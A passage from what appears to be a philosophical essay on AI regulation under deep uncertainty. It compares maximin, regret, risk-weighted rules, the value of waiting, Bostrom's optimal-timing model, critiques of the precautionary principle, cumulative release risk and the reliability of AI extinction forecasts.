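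He also warns against applying the rule to every danger separately. A society facing many uncertain catastrophes could spend all its money on averting one or two and have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90 per cent chance of happening. He thinks no simple rule is adequate in the hardest cases, so officials have to use judgment. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he lists AI as a possible case.

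### Tokson's case for maximin

Tokson (2024) makes a less guarded argument in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. *AI Snake Oil*, a publication by computer scientists that is sceptical of many claims about AI, holds that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law, and that governments already regulate on uncertain estimates in areas such as climate change and pandemics. He calls AI a prime example of a technology for which maximin is appropriate, because its future is uncertain and most experts in the field think it could be catastrophic. He therefore prefers regulating now to waiting.

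Tokson is right that uncertainty alone does not rule out regulation, but it takes more than that to justify maximin. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. If officials accept that figure, they do not need maximin. At 10 per cent, proceeding in the table is worth −10 and restricting 35, so expected value already favours restriction. If they reject the figure as guesswork, they can appeal to maximin, but then the survey can only help to show that the threat is realistic. (Whether anyone can estimate the risk at all is a separate dispute.)

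Tokson also says that policymakers who follow maximin can maximise welfare. Nobody can know that without probabilities, since the strategy reduces welfare whenever the feared danger turns out not to exist. The law he supports is also much milder than maximin would suggest. He calls California's proposed SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models, a small step in the right direction. Officials who looked only at the worst case would choose a complete halt over this bill if they thought a halt would work. Tokson avoids that conclusion because he allows that the estimated benefits of innovation might outweigh the estimated harms, which makes his position closer to Sunstein's than to strict maximin.

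### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Officials can count good outcomes without treating a gain like a loss of the same size. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule that gives worse outcomes extra weight. The rule starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a number smaller than the improvement's probability. A cautious person might use the square of the probability.

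Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI is dangerous. Proceeding guarantees at least −1,000, with a 95 per cent chance of doing 1,100 better. The cautious person squares that 95 per cent chance, so she values proceeding at −1,000 + 0.9025 × 1,100, or roughly −7. She values restricting at about 35, so she restricts, although expected value favours proceeding. She restricts once the chance of danger exceeds 2.9 per cent, while expected value favours restricting only above 5.7 per cent. But if a safe AI were worth 1,000 instead of 100, she would proceed, whereas a follower of maximin would still restrict.

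Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are about their own lives, for example in whether they train as a lawyer or take a chance on music. When we choose for others and don't know their attitude to risk, she argues, we should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, and take a risk only if every reasonable person would take it. She applies this to future people who will live with today's climate policy. Her argument applies just as naturally to members of the public who haven't been consulted about an AI training run.

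This justifies precaution better than maximin does, since it explains why a government should be more careful than a gambler without requiring it to ignore benefits. But it needs a probability, or at least a range. It would settle the matter if experts agreed on 3 to 5 per cent, but not if they agreed only on 1 to 20 per cent. A related paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), argues that caution about bad outcomes supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. That seems right for AI, because people who fear extinction would hardly be reassured to learn that its probability was exactly 10 per cent.

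### The value of waiting

All these rules treat the decision as final, but a government can also postpone it and learn more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government is deciding whether to develop a wilderness but does not yet know how much it is worth. If the government waits, it can still build after learning that the land is worth little, but if it builds now, it cannot restore land that turns out to be valuable. Preservation is therefore worth more than a comparison of today's estimates would show. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally involve "some restriction of the activity".

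Economists call the extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If no new information is coming, quasi-option value is not a reason to wait.

We can add waiting to the table. Suppose a delay lowers the payoff by 5 points but lets officials learn for certain whether the AI is safe. They then proceed if it is safe, for a total of 95, and restrict it if it is dangerous, for a total of −15.

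| | If the AI proves safe | If the AI proves dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | +100 | −1,000 | 990 |
| Restrict for good | +40 | −10 | 60 |
| Wait, then decide | +95 | −15 | 5 |

By expected value, waiting is best if the probability of danger is between about 0.5 and 92 per cent. This covers the whole range of 1 to 20 per cent, which did not determine the choice when there were only two options. Minimax regret also favours waiting. Maximin favours a permanent restriction, because the worst outcome of waiting is −15, slightly worse than the −10 from restricting permanently. This makes maximin hard to defend, since it forbids officials to give up 5 points to find out whether they are needlessly giving up 60.

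The result depends on assumptions that favour waiting. If the delay reduced the score by 50 points instead of 5, waiting would be best only for probabilities between about 5 and 17 per cent, and the experts' range would again be too wide to settle the choice. If officials learned nothing during the delay, they would face the original choice with fewer points.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reports a broader result that Christian Gollier and colleagues published in 2000. When today's actions can irreversibly increase future risk and people expect to learn more, greater scientific uncertainty can make stricter early measures optimal. Even in theory, though, more uncertainty does not always justify more restriction. For harmful substances that build up as people consume, the result holds only under certain conditions, including that people's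 prudence (how strongly an uncertain future makes them save) is at least twice their aversion to risk, on the measures economists use.

### When delay is irreversible too

Delay also causes irreversible losses. The OECD mentions that firms cannot recover money spent on equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats, even if the policy changes. For AI, the gravest such loss is that people may die before a cure arrives.

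In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a mathematical model around the harm of delay. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human abilities. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about its dangers, compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

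He first assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

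Bostrom then assumes that people can delay superintelligence while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the optimal delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before adjusting for discounting or risk aversion.

| How much of the risk research removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
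| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A rough calculation explains the pattern. With 40 years left on average, a person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying during a year's delay. If the launch risk is 20 per cent and a year's research removes a tenth of it, the chance of surviving the launch rises from 80 to 82 per cent, an improvement of 1 part in 40. The gain and the loss are about equal, so only a short delay is worthwhile. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, the same research raises the chance of survival from 50 to 55 per cent, which is well worth a year's delay.

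The model needs probabilities, so it can't replace a rule for choosing without them. But it shows when not knowing the probability matters less. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is between 2.6 and 4.9 years for every starting risk in the model from 20 to 99 per cent. If research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at a starting risk of 95 per cent.

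That recommendation is good reason to question the assumptions, some of which are easy to change. Few people would accept a coin toss to double their remaining life or end it, so extra centuries may be worth less to them than the years they already expect. If people also value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, launching is never optimal in the model if the risk stays at 50 per cent.

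The most important assumption is that only people alive today count. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom notes his earlier finding that, in theory, very long delays can be right if those generations count and the delays make extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse the view that only existing people count. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

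The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient accepts the danger of an operation for himself, but a developer who launched superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who had refused. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. The old and the ill have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait for better odds. On Mill's principle, being willing to take the risk doesn't entitle some people to impose it on the rest. But those who want to wait also impose their choice on others, since some of the ill will die during the delay.

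The paper's most useful proposal for a government is to pause after a system is built but before it is fully deployed. Bostrom thinks that researchers will learn most once they have the actual system to study, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. He also replaces a fixed launch date with a policy that depends on test results. In one version, a system with an 80 per cent risk has an 80 per cent chance of failing each test, and one with a 10 per cent risk has a 10 per cent chance. Officials launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom starts by treating seven possible levels of risk as equally likely, which is Laplace's method again, but evidence from repeated tests gradually replaces that guess.

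This complicates the case for ordering the developer to wait before training. If people can learn about the model only by studying it, they will learn less from a delay before training than from a pause after it. But if training could cause the catastrophe, a pause afterwards would come too late. The developer may have to take part of the risk to measure it, unlike the government in Arrow and Fisher's example, which could study the wilderness without building on it.

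### Red, amber and green lights

Kaivanto models how officials should respond to imperfect tests. He wants to reconcile the weak precautionary principle with the innovation principle, which an industry group has promoted in the European Union since 2013. The modest form of the innovation principle requires officials to assess fully how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Stronger versions let innovation go ahead until somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

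His model comes from signal detection theory, which is about deciding whether a noisy signal means something. Officials choose a cut-off and treat an AI as dangerous if its test score is above it. A low cut-off works like the lenient standard of evidence for chemicals, and a high one like the strict standard. The best cut-off depends on the probability of danger, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and how well the tests distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones.

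With the figures from the first table, wrongly restricting a safe AI costs 60 and wrongly allowing a dangerous one costs 990. Officials should restrict the AI if its score is more than L times as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a safe one, where

**L = (1 − p)/p × 60/990**

If p is 10 per cent, L is about 0.55, so they should restrict unless the score points towards safety by nearly two to one. If p is 1 per cent, L is 6, so they need substantial evidence of danger to restrict. If p is 5.7 per cent, L is 1, so a score that is equally likely from either kind of system leaves them undecided, as the calculation of expected value did.

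The next table shows how the best cut-off performs with poor and good tests. On average, dangerous systems score higher than safe ones by 0.2 standard deviations on the poor tests and 2 standard deviations on the good tests.

| Probability of danger | Poor tests: share of safe systems restricted | Poor tests: share of dangerous systems restricted | Good tests: share of safe systems restricted | Good tests: share of dangerous systems restricted |
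|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 99.8% | 99.9% | 24% | 90% |
| 1 per cent | Almost none | Almost none | 3% | 54% |

With poor tests, officials should restrict almost everything in one case and almost nothing in the other, whatever the scores. Kaivanto calls these a red light and a green light. He identifies the red light with the weak precautionary principle, because officials act without waiting for better science, and the green light with the modest innovation principle. Under an amber light, which falls between them, officials wait and monitor. The two principles are therefore compatible, because they apply to different values of the same quantities. They conflict only if somebody treats one kind of mistake as infinitely bad, as people do when they refuse to trade a value against anything else.

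The model also explains why arguments about AI become polarised. If people don't trust the tests at all, even a small difference in their estimates of the expected costs can move them from a green light to a red one. Each side can then reason correctly from its own figures, and no test result will change anyone's mind. Better tests reduce this disagreement, which gives both sides a reason to invest in them.

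Kaivanto uses the model to defend regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. They usually last about six months, according to a World Bank study he cites. The small scale limits the damage a mistake can do, so officials can begin with an amber light and learn enough to change it to red or green. Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox in 2024 for AI used as a medical device.

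He does not think the method works for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. A hospital can list what might go wrong with software that reads X-rays, but nobody can list every use that careless or criminal people might find for a general-purpose model, so officials cannot work out the costs they need to apply the method. These models also spread easily across borders, and some can run on a user's own computer. The government could therefore use a trial to learn a good deal about a medical product built on a foundation model, but much less about whether to permit the model itself.

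Kaivanto admits that opposing interest groups will contest the figures even for narrower products. His formula also requires a value for p, so it doesn't solve the officials' original problem. If the tests are poor and experts agree only that the probability of danger is between 1 and 20 per cent, the formula supports going ahead at one end of the range but not at the other.

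## Whether precaution is incoherent or paralysing

The decision table for the training run left out the possibility that restriction itself causes a disaster. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution seems to give guidance only when people overlook such dangers. He was attacking a strong version of the principle, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires the state to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation creates possible risks too, so officials who followed this version could neither regulate nor leave things alone. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein calls incoherence the real problem with the strongest forms of the principle.

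The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm made a similar complaint about medicine in 2002. When a government holds back a risky new treatment, patients the treatment would have saved may die. Officials who had to guard against every threat of serious harm would therefore also have to guard against their own delays.

### Danger on both sides

The most serious risk of restricting AI is that a careless rival or an unaccountable state gains power as a result. We can add this to the table as a third possibility, in which the developer's model would have been safe and useful, but restricting it lets the rival win.

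| | If the AI proves safe | If the AI proves dangerous | If restriction hands power to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −1,000 | +50 |
| Restrict | +40 | −10 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome is now −1,000 whatever officials do, so maximin gives a tie. The largest regret from proceeding is still 990, while the largest regret from restricting is 1,050, because officials get −1,000 when they could have had 50. Minimax regret therefore narrowly favours proceeding. Neither result is robust, because both rules would favour restriction if the loss from the rival's victory were 900 instead of 1,000, and nobody can measure such losses to within a tenth.

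Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein chose an unusually demanding version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall says the objection assumes both that any risk triggers the principle and that acting and refraining are usually about equally dangerous. But most formulations cover only severe threats, and in the historical cases one option was usually much more dangerous than the other. Taking lead out of petrol, for example, cost money but did not threaten catastrophe.

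This answer works well for lead but less well for AI, where both dangers may be severe. The philosopher Stephen John replies differently, holding that a government's duty not to harm people overrides its duty to benefit them. On that view, permitting something harmful is worse than losing a cure, which answers Harris and Holm, at least for people who accept the distinction. But it doesn't help with the rival, because the rival's victory would be a harm and not just a missed benefit.

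Daniel Steel's requirement of proportionality is more useful. A version of the principle must not rule out the precaution it recommends, so the remedy has to pass the same test as the threat. Suppose officials act on any catastrophe that has a scientifically plausible mechanism. Harm from the model may qualify, but so may a rival's victory if the model is restricted. This version is then inconsistent, and officials must require stronger evidence. They might look for signs that the mechanism is already at work, such as a test in which a model tried to escape, or intelligence that a rival is about to catch up. They should restrict the model if only the danger from it meets the higher standard, but may not if only the danger from the rival does.

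Under proportionality, officials therefore compare the evidence for the two dangers instead of treating them as tied. If both are equally well supported at every standard, the comparison gives no verdict, but officials can then look for a remedy that provokes neither. Suppose they could wait, lose 5 points, and learn which column of the table they are in. They would end up with 95, −15 or 45. The worst outcome would be −15 and the largest regret 5, so both maximin and minimax regret would favour waiting. But if the rival could overtake the developer during the delay, the worst outcome of waiting would again be −1,000.

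Officials who had probabilities for the two dangers could compare them directly. If the rival had a 10 per cent chance of winning, restriction would have the higher expected value only if the AI had more than about a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous. Without the rival, that threshold would be 5.7 per cent. When restriction carries its own danger, precaution needs a stronger justification, but not every choice is wrong.

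### Safety measures that make the first failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that even a safety measure that leaves the developer free to continue can increase the total risk. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so anyone who cares about her should refuse.

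Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will happen sooner or later. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

An optimist would reject the first premise because safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. They add that safety requires precision and damage does not, so safety becomes harder to achieve as the stakes rise. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and a brief lapse could be catastrophic once AI was powerful enough. They expect the same problems to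 defeat attempts to limit the damage after a failure.

The focus on the first failure is also questionable. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but is clearly right. They reply that the AI case is less simple, because a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, and because AI that seems safe may attract money that speeds up dangerous work.

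The argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose a failure now would do 10 units of harm and a later one would do 100. A safety measure that only postpones the failure makes the expected harm ten times greater. One that also cuts the chance of failure to less than 10 per cent reduces the expected harm. Nobody knows whether most AI safeguards are of the first kind or the second. Cappelen and colleagues mention the possible reply that we can't assign probabilities to such events. This is a serious objection because the argument compares expected outcomes.

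The argument does not apply to every precaution. Chalk helps the climber go higher, but an order to stop training is more like an order to come down, because it would keep AI from becoming more powerful in the hands of the developer who received it. Cappelen and colleagues accordingly list bans on some kinds of research and restrictions on hardware among the possible consequences of their view. Steel's test could also accommodate the argument, since a safety measure that made a catastrophe more likely would fail the test.

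### Peterson's proof

Martin Peterson's objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) is more abstract. He argues that anyone who uses precaution to choose between actions will contradict other principles of rational choice. His proof needs no numerical probabilities, only judgments that some outcomes are more likely than others. He divides outcomes into fatal and non-fatal, and lets the defender of precaution decide roughly where the line falls. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions of Peterson's stronger theorem, which in plain words are these:

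- Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other. This does not apply to negligible risks.
- Trade-offs: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the loss.
- Dominance: do not prefer an act to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
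- Ordering: be able to rank any two acts, and do so consistently, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The precaution condition conflicts with the trade-off condition. Suppose a cautious plan for developing AI has a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and offers modest benefits, while a bold plan has a 3 per cent risk and offers large benefits. If 3 per cent counts as sufficiently more than 1 per cent, the precaution condition requires officials to prefer the cautious plan, however large the benefits of the bold one. But the trade-off condition implies that for some plans like these, the extra safety exactly makes up for the lost benefits, so officials should be indifferent. They cannot prefer one plan and also be indifferent between the two. Peterson concludes that precaution can guide what people believe or how they make decisions, but not which act they choose.

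Boyer-Kassem thinks the trade-off condition begs the question. Peterson himself describes the idea behind precaution as the conviction that people should avoid some outcomes even if accepting the risk could bring enormous benefits. Anyone who holds that conviction will reject the trade-off condition, so it is no surprise that combining the two produces a contradiction.

He also objects that Peterson's precaution condition depends only on the most likely route to a fatal outcome. In his example, a nuclear power plant is leaking, and a repair team can try one of two methods. To add figures, suppose the first method kills the team in four situations, each with a probability of 10 per cent, and the second kills them in one situation with a probability of 20 per cent. The first method is twice as dangerous, with a total risk of 40 per cent. But under Peterson's condition the team should still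 choose it, because each of its fatal situations is less likely than the second method's single one. Describing the four situations as one would reverse the recommendation, although nothing about the plant has changed.

Finally, Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson assumes people can list every possible outcome. Defenders of precaution often have in mind cases where people can't, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Peterson replied to all of these objections, and Boyer-Kassem stood by them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

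Later work has made the conflict harder to escape. Steel had objected that any claim about how much safety exactly makes up for a given loss of benefits would be arbitrary. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* dropped the requirement of an exact balance. Rush Stewart's *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* goes further. His proof allows for likelihoods and values that nobody can compare, and it does not need the dominance and ordering conditions. He replaces the trade-off condition with the assumption that, for at least one pair of plans, officials may choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. His version also counts every route to the catastrophe, so the repair-team example does not affect it.

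Stewart doubts that precaution has any interesting use unless people can specify some outcomes, even if only provisionally. That seems right for the developer's case, because officials who fear a catastrophe can describe at least roughly what they fear.

Given Stewart's result, defenders of precaution must accept either that no benefit ever justifies a significantly higher risk of catastrophe or that Peterson's precaution condition is too strong. The second is more plausible. The European Commission doesn't need Peterson's condition, because it treats a possible disaster as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The proof shows that an absolute ban on trading safety for benefits is inconsistent with a willingness to make such trades, but it doesn't refute a principle that gives catastrophe great weight and still allows some trades.

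Stewart describes one way to combine the two kinds of reasoning. Officials keep only the options that are best under at least one of the probabilities they consider reasonable, then choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest. This rule avoids some of maximin's worst mistakes. If the chance that the AI is dangerous lies between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, and we leave out the rival, restriction is never the best option, so officials discard it and proceed. If the chance lies between 1 and 20 per cent, officials keep both options. The lowest expected value is −120 for proceeding and 30 for restricting, so they restrict.

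The rule can also settle the case with the rival. In the table, the chance that the AI is dangerous stays between 1 and 20 per cent, while the chance that restriction gives power to the rival varies.

| Chance that restriction hands power to the rival | Lowest expected value of proceeding | Lowest expected value of restricting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 per cent | −122.5 | −22 | Restrict |
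| 1 to 20 per cent | −130 | −178 | Proceed |

Under complete Knightian uncertainty, when officials can't set any range at all, the rule gives the same tie as maximin, so it helps only when uncertainty is bounded. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that officials first avoid catastrophe and only then compare expected values. Their version will appeal to people who think almost no benefit could justify risking catastrophe, but it protects less against overreacting to a remote risk.

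### Idle fears and the return of evidence

Peterson's precaution condition sets aside negligible risks, and Boyer-Kassem notes that without such a limit, precaution could apply to any far-fetched outcome. Regulators call this the *de minimis* principle, under which they ignore risks below some minimum probability. But a limit strict enough to exclude idle fears may also exclude the unlikely catastrophes that people wanted a precautionary principle to prevent. Carter and Peterson pose the puzzle of how to defend a plausible version of precaution that the *de minimis* principle would not defeat.

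A precautionary principle without any threshold leads back to paralysis, because anyone can invent a disaster for either side of any question. The man who feared that a radio telescope would attract hostile visitors had no evidence, but he described a catastrophe, so officials must not build it. If a second man warns, also without evidence, that only this telescope could detect an unknown object on course to destroy the Earth, officials must also build it.

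A probability threshold would exclude both men, but it requires probabilities that nobody has under deep uncertainty. An evidence threshold avoids that problem, but critics say that precaution then has no point. Sunstein considers the weaker versions trivial because everyone already agrees that a lack of proof does not justify inaction. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon interprets a weak version as merely permitting precautions, and observes that people could comply with it without ever taking any.

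The charge of triviality is too harsh. A principle that rules out waiting for conclusive proof would have made a difference in cases like asbestos. Evidence can also be substantial without amounting to proof. Randall's own version requires "credible scientific evidence of plausible threat" and then calls for measures beyond ordinary risk management. That requirement excludes both men's telescope stories without demanding certainty.

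But this brings precaution close to Mill, at least on the evidential reading of "definite risk". An official following Randall would ask the developer's critics for much the same evidence as one following Mill. Mill's principle needs an evidential threshold as much as precaution does, because on the determinate reading alone, idle fears could count as definite risks. Neither Mill nor Randall says exactly how high that threshold should be.

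The threshold is a bigger problem for defenders of precaution than for Mill. He never suggested that the state could use force without grounds, whereas part of the appeal of strong precaution is the promise of protection before the grounds are available. If the threshold is not met, Mill's principle requires the state to leave the developer alone, while a defender of precaution would say only that the state lacks one reason for interfering and may have others.

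Banning a technology until there is evidence about its dangers can also prevent researchers from gathering that evidence. Harris and Holm give the example of genetically modified plants. Uncertainty about the plants' dangers was greatest before anyone had produced one, when there were theoretical models of possible harm but no data. If officials had banned the plants because of these models, nobody could have done the experiments needed to test them. The same reasoning would have blocked almost any new technology.

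Officials can usually avoid this by letting researchers experiment where mistakes do little harm. A laboratory can grow a few modified plants before a farmer plants a field of them. Randall adds that officials may act on weaker evidence if the remedy is likely to produce more evidence, which favours small trials over bans. AI developers can likewise train small models and test them on isolated computers. But this works less well if a dangerous ability appears only in a large model, because the small trial would miss it. Somebody eventually has to decide about the large model on incomplete evidence, whether they follow Mill's principle or a precautionary one.

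### One release at a time

Thresholds also exclude small risks that can add up, which is the weakness Huemer found in cut-offs. Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that risks large enough to call for precaution typically build up over time, so a precautionary principle has to govern a series of decisions, not just one.

Suppose each release of a new AI model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and officials take precautions only when the chance reaches 1 per cent. No single release qualifies. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty releases is

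**1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%**

This is almost five times the threshold. The total passes 1 per cent at the eleventh release.

It is hard to explain why officials should stop there. If the first ten releases went well, those risks are in the past, and the eleventh is no more dangerous than the first. Officials who look only at the next release will never find that the risk reaches the threshold. If they try to limit the total risk instead, Thoma expects them to procrastinate. People tend to ignore risks they have already survived, and when a threshold is vague, one more release never seems to cross it.

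Vredenburgh applies this problem to AI. She thinks precaution would probably require officials to go ahead with a release if they consider it alone, because they would see a tiny risk and a significant benefit, such as a better medical service. If they consider all the releases together, they would probably have to be cautious. The principle does not specify which set of decisions they should consider, so people who agree on every probability can still disagree about what it recommends. Her claim about single releases is slightly too strong, because a precautionary principle gives no instruction below its threshold. The ordinary weighing of costs and benefits would still favour the release, so the practical result is the same.

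Vredenburgh thinks the problem is worst for what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risks, in which many systems gradually make society more fragile until a shock makes it collapse. She compares them to financial crises. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so early failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until reserves fell below a tipping point. Similarly, each AI system that a hospital, bank or army adopts may seem harmless, but together they leave society less able to recover. Regulators now use stress tests to see how banks would cope with sudden shocks, and Vredenburgh wants comparable ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI.

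She doubts that politicians will consider the whole series of releases, given how they have dealt with climate change. Some philosophers think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban powerful AI. Vredenburgh calls relying on such an accident the "deploy and hope for accidents" strategy. Her moral objection is that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be treating its victims as a mere means to saving others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to bring about a ban without ending humanity.

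The figure of 4.9 per cent is correct only if the risks from different releases are independent. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the standard way of building models is fatally flawed, and that any flaw would become apparent at the first release. The risk from fifty releases would still be 0.1 per cent, and a safe first release would be strong evidence that the rest would be safe too. Accumulative risks, by contrast, may grow faster than the number of releases. Officials cannot simply add up the risks without knowing how they are related.

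The harm principle has the same gap if the state applies it to each act separately. Suppose officials count a release as a definite risk only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is at least 1 per cent. They would have to permit all fifty releases. Each developer could truthfully say that its model posed no definite risk, and after a catastrophe, forty-nine might truthfully say they had not caused it.

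Feinberg's sliding scale does better in simple cases, because it weighs each risk against the benefits instead of ignoring risks below a fixed threshold. Suppose each release brings a benefit of 100 and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000. The expected loss from one release is 10, so officials should allow it. For fifty releases, the expected loss is about 490 and the benefit is 5,000, so officials should still allow them. But the method requires probabilities, and it can fail for accumulative risks. If no single system has a measurable effect on society's resilience, officials will enter zero for each one and miss their combined harm.

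Applying either principle to a policy for all releases, instead of to each release separately, can close the gap. This suits precaution, since the Wingspread statement and similar texts refer to an "activity", which can mean a whole industry. The harm principle is harder to apply this way because it protects each person from interference, so the developer of the eleventh model can object that the state is restraining it because of what ten others did.

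The state can meet much of this complaint by setting a limit on total risk in advance and dividing it fairly. Fifty releases would stay within a total risk of 1 per cent if none carried more than about 0.02 per cent. Fisheries regulators use quotas in a similar way, even though no single boat could exhaust the stock. But they can weigh a catch, whereas nobody can yet measure a 0.02 per cent risk of catastrophe. A limit on AI would therefore have to use something officials can count, such as the number of very large training runs.

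## How definite the risks of frontier AI are

Nobody can measure such risks, but many people have estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and politicians now quote their figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. Tokson was answering the argument of their book *AI Snake Oil* when he defended maximin. They don't mind if academics forecast extinction or companies use the forecasts for their own plans, but they object to states restricting people because of them.

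### Why the estimates are hard to justify

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only a fifth or so. For extinction by AI, the reference classes people have proposed are animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps answer the main questions, which are whether developers will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

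A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can estimate from them how often huge ones occur, though nobody has seen one. Scientists can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on future technology and on how people govern it.

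Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only a personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Having been right about other things is not enough reason to trust that judgment. For example, nobody should believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record could ever show who is good at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They differ only on events with a probability below 1 per cent, which make up one in a hundred, so their scores are almost the same.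 Under the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Under the Brier score, the other standard method they consider, it would take about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes a small difference in skill hard to distinguish from luck. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question was about an event with a probability below 1 per cent, about a thousand would be enough. So it is easier to catch people who exaggerate small risks than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But a thousand settled questions about rare events is still a lot, and a good score on them would not prove that somebody can forecast the end of humanity.

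### What forecasters have estimated

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar counts 89 of them as experts and 80 as superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

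| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' upper figure is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower figure. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines, with no quantitative models behind it.

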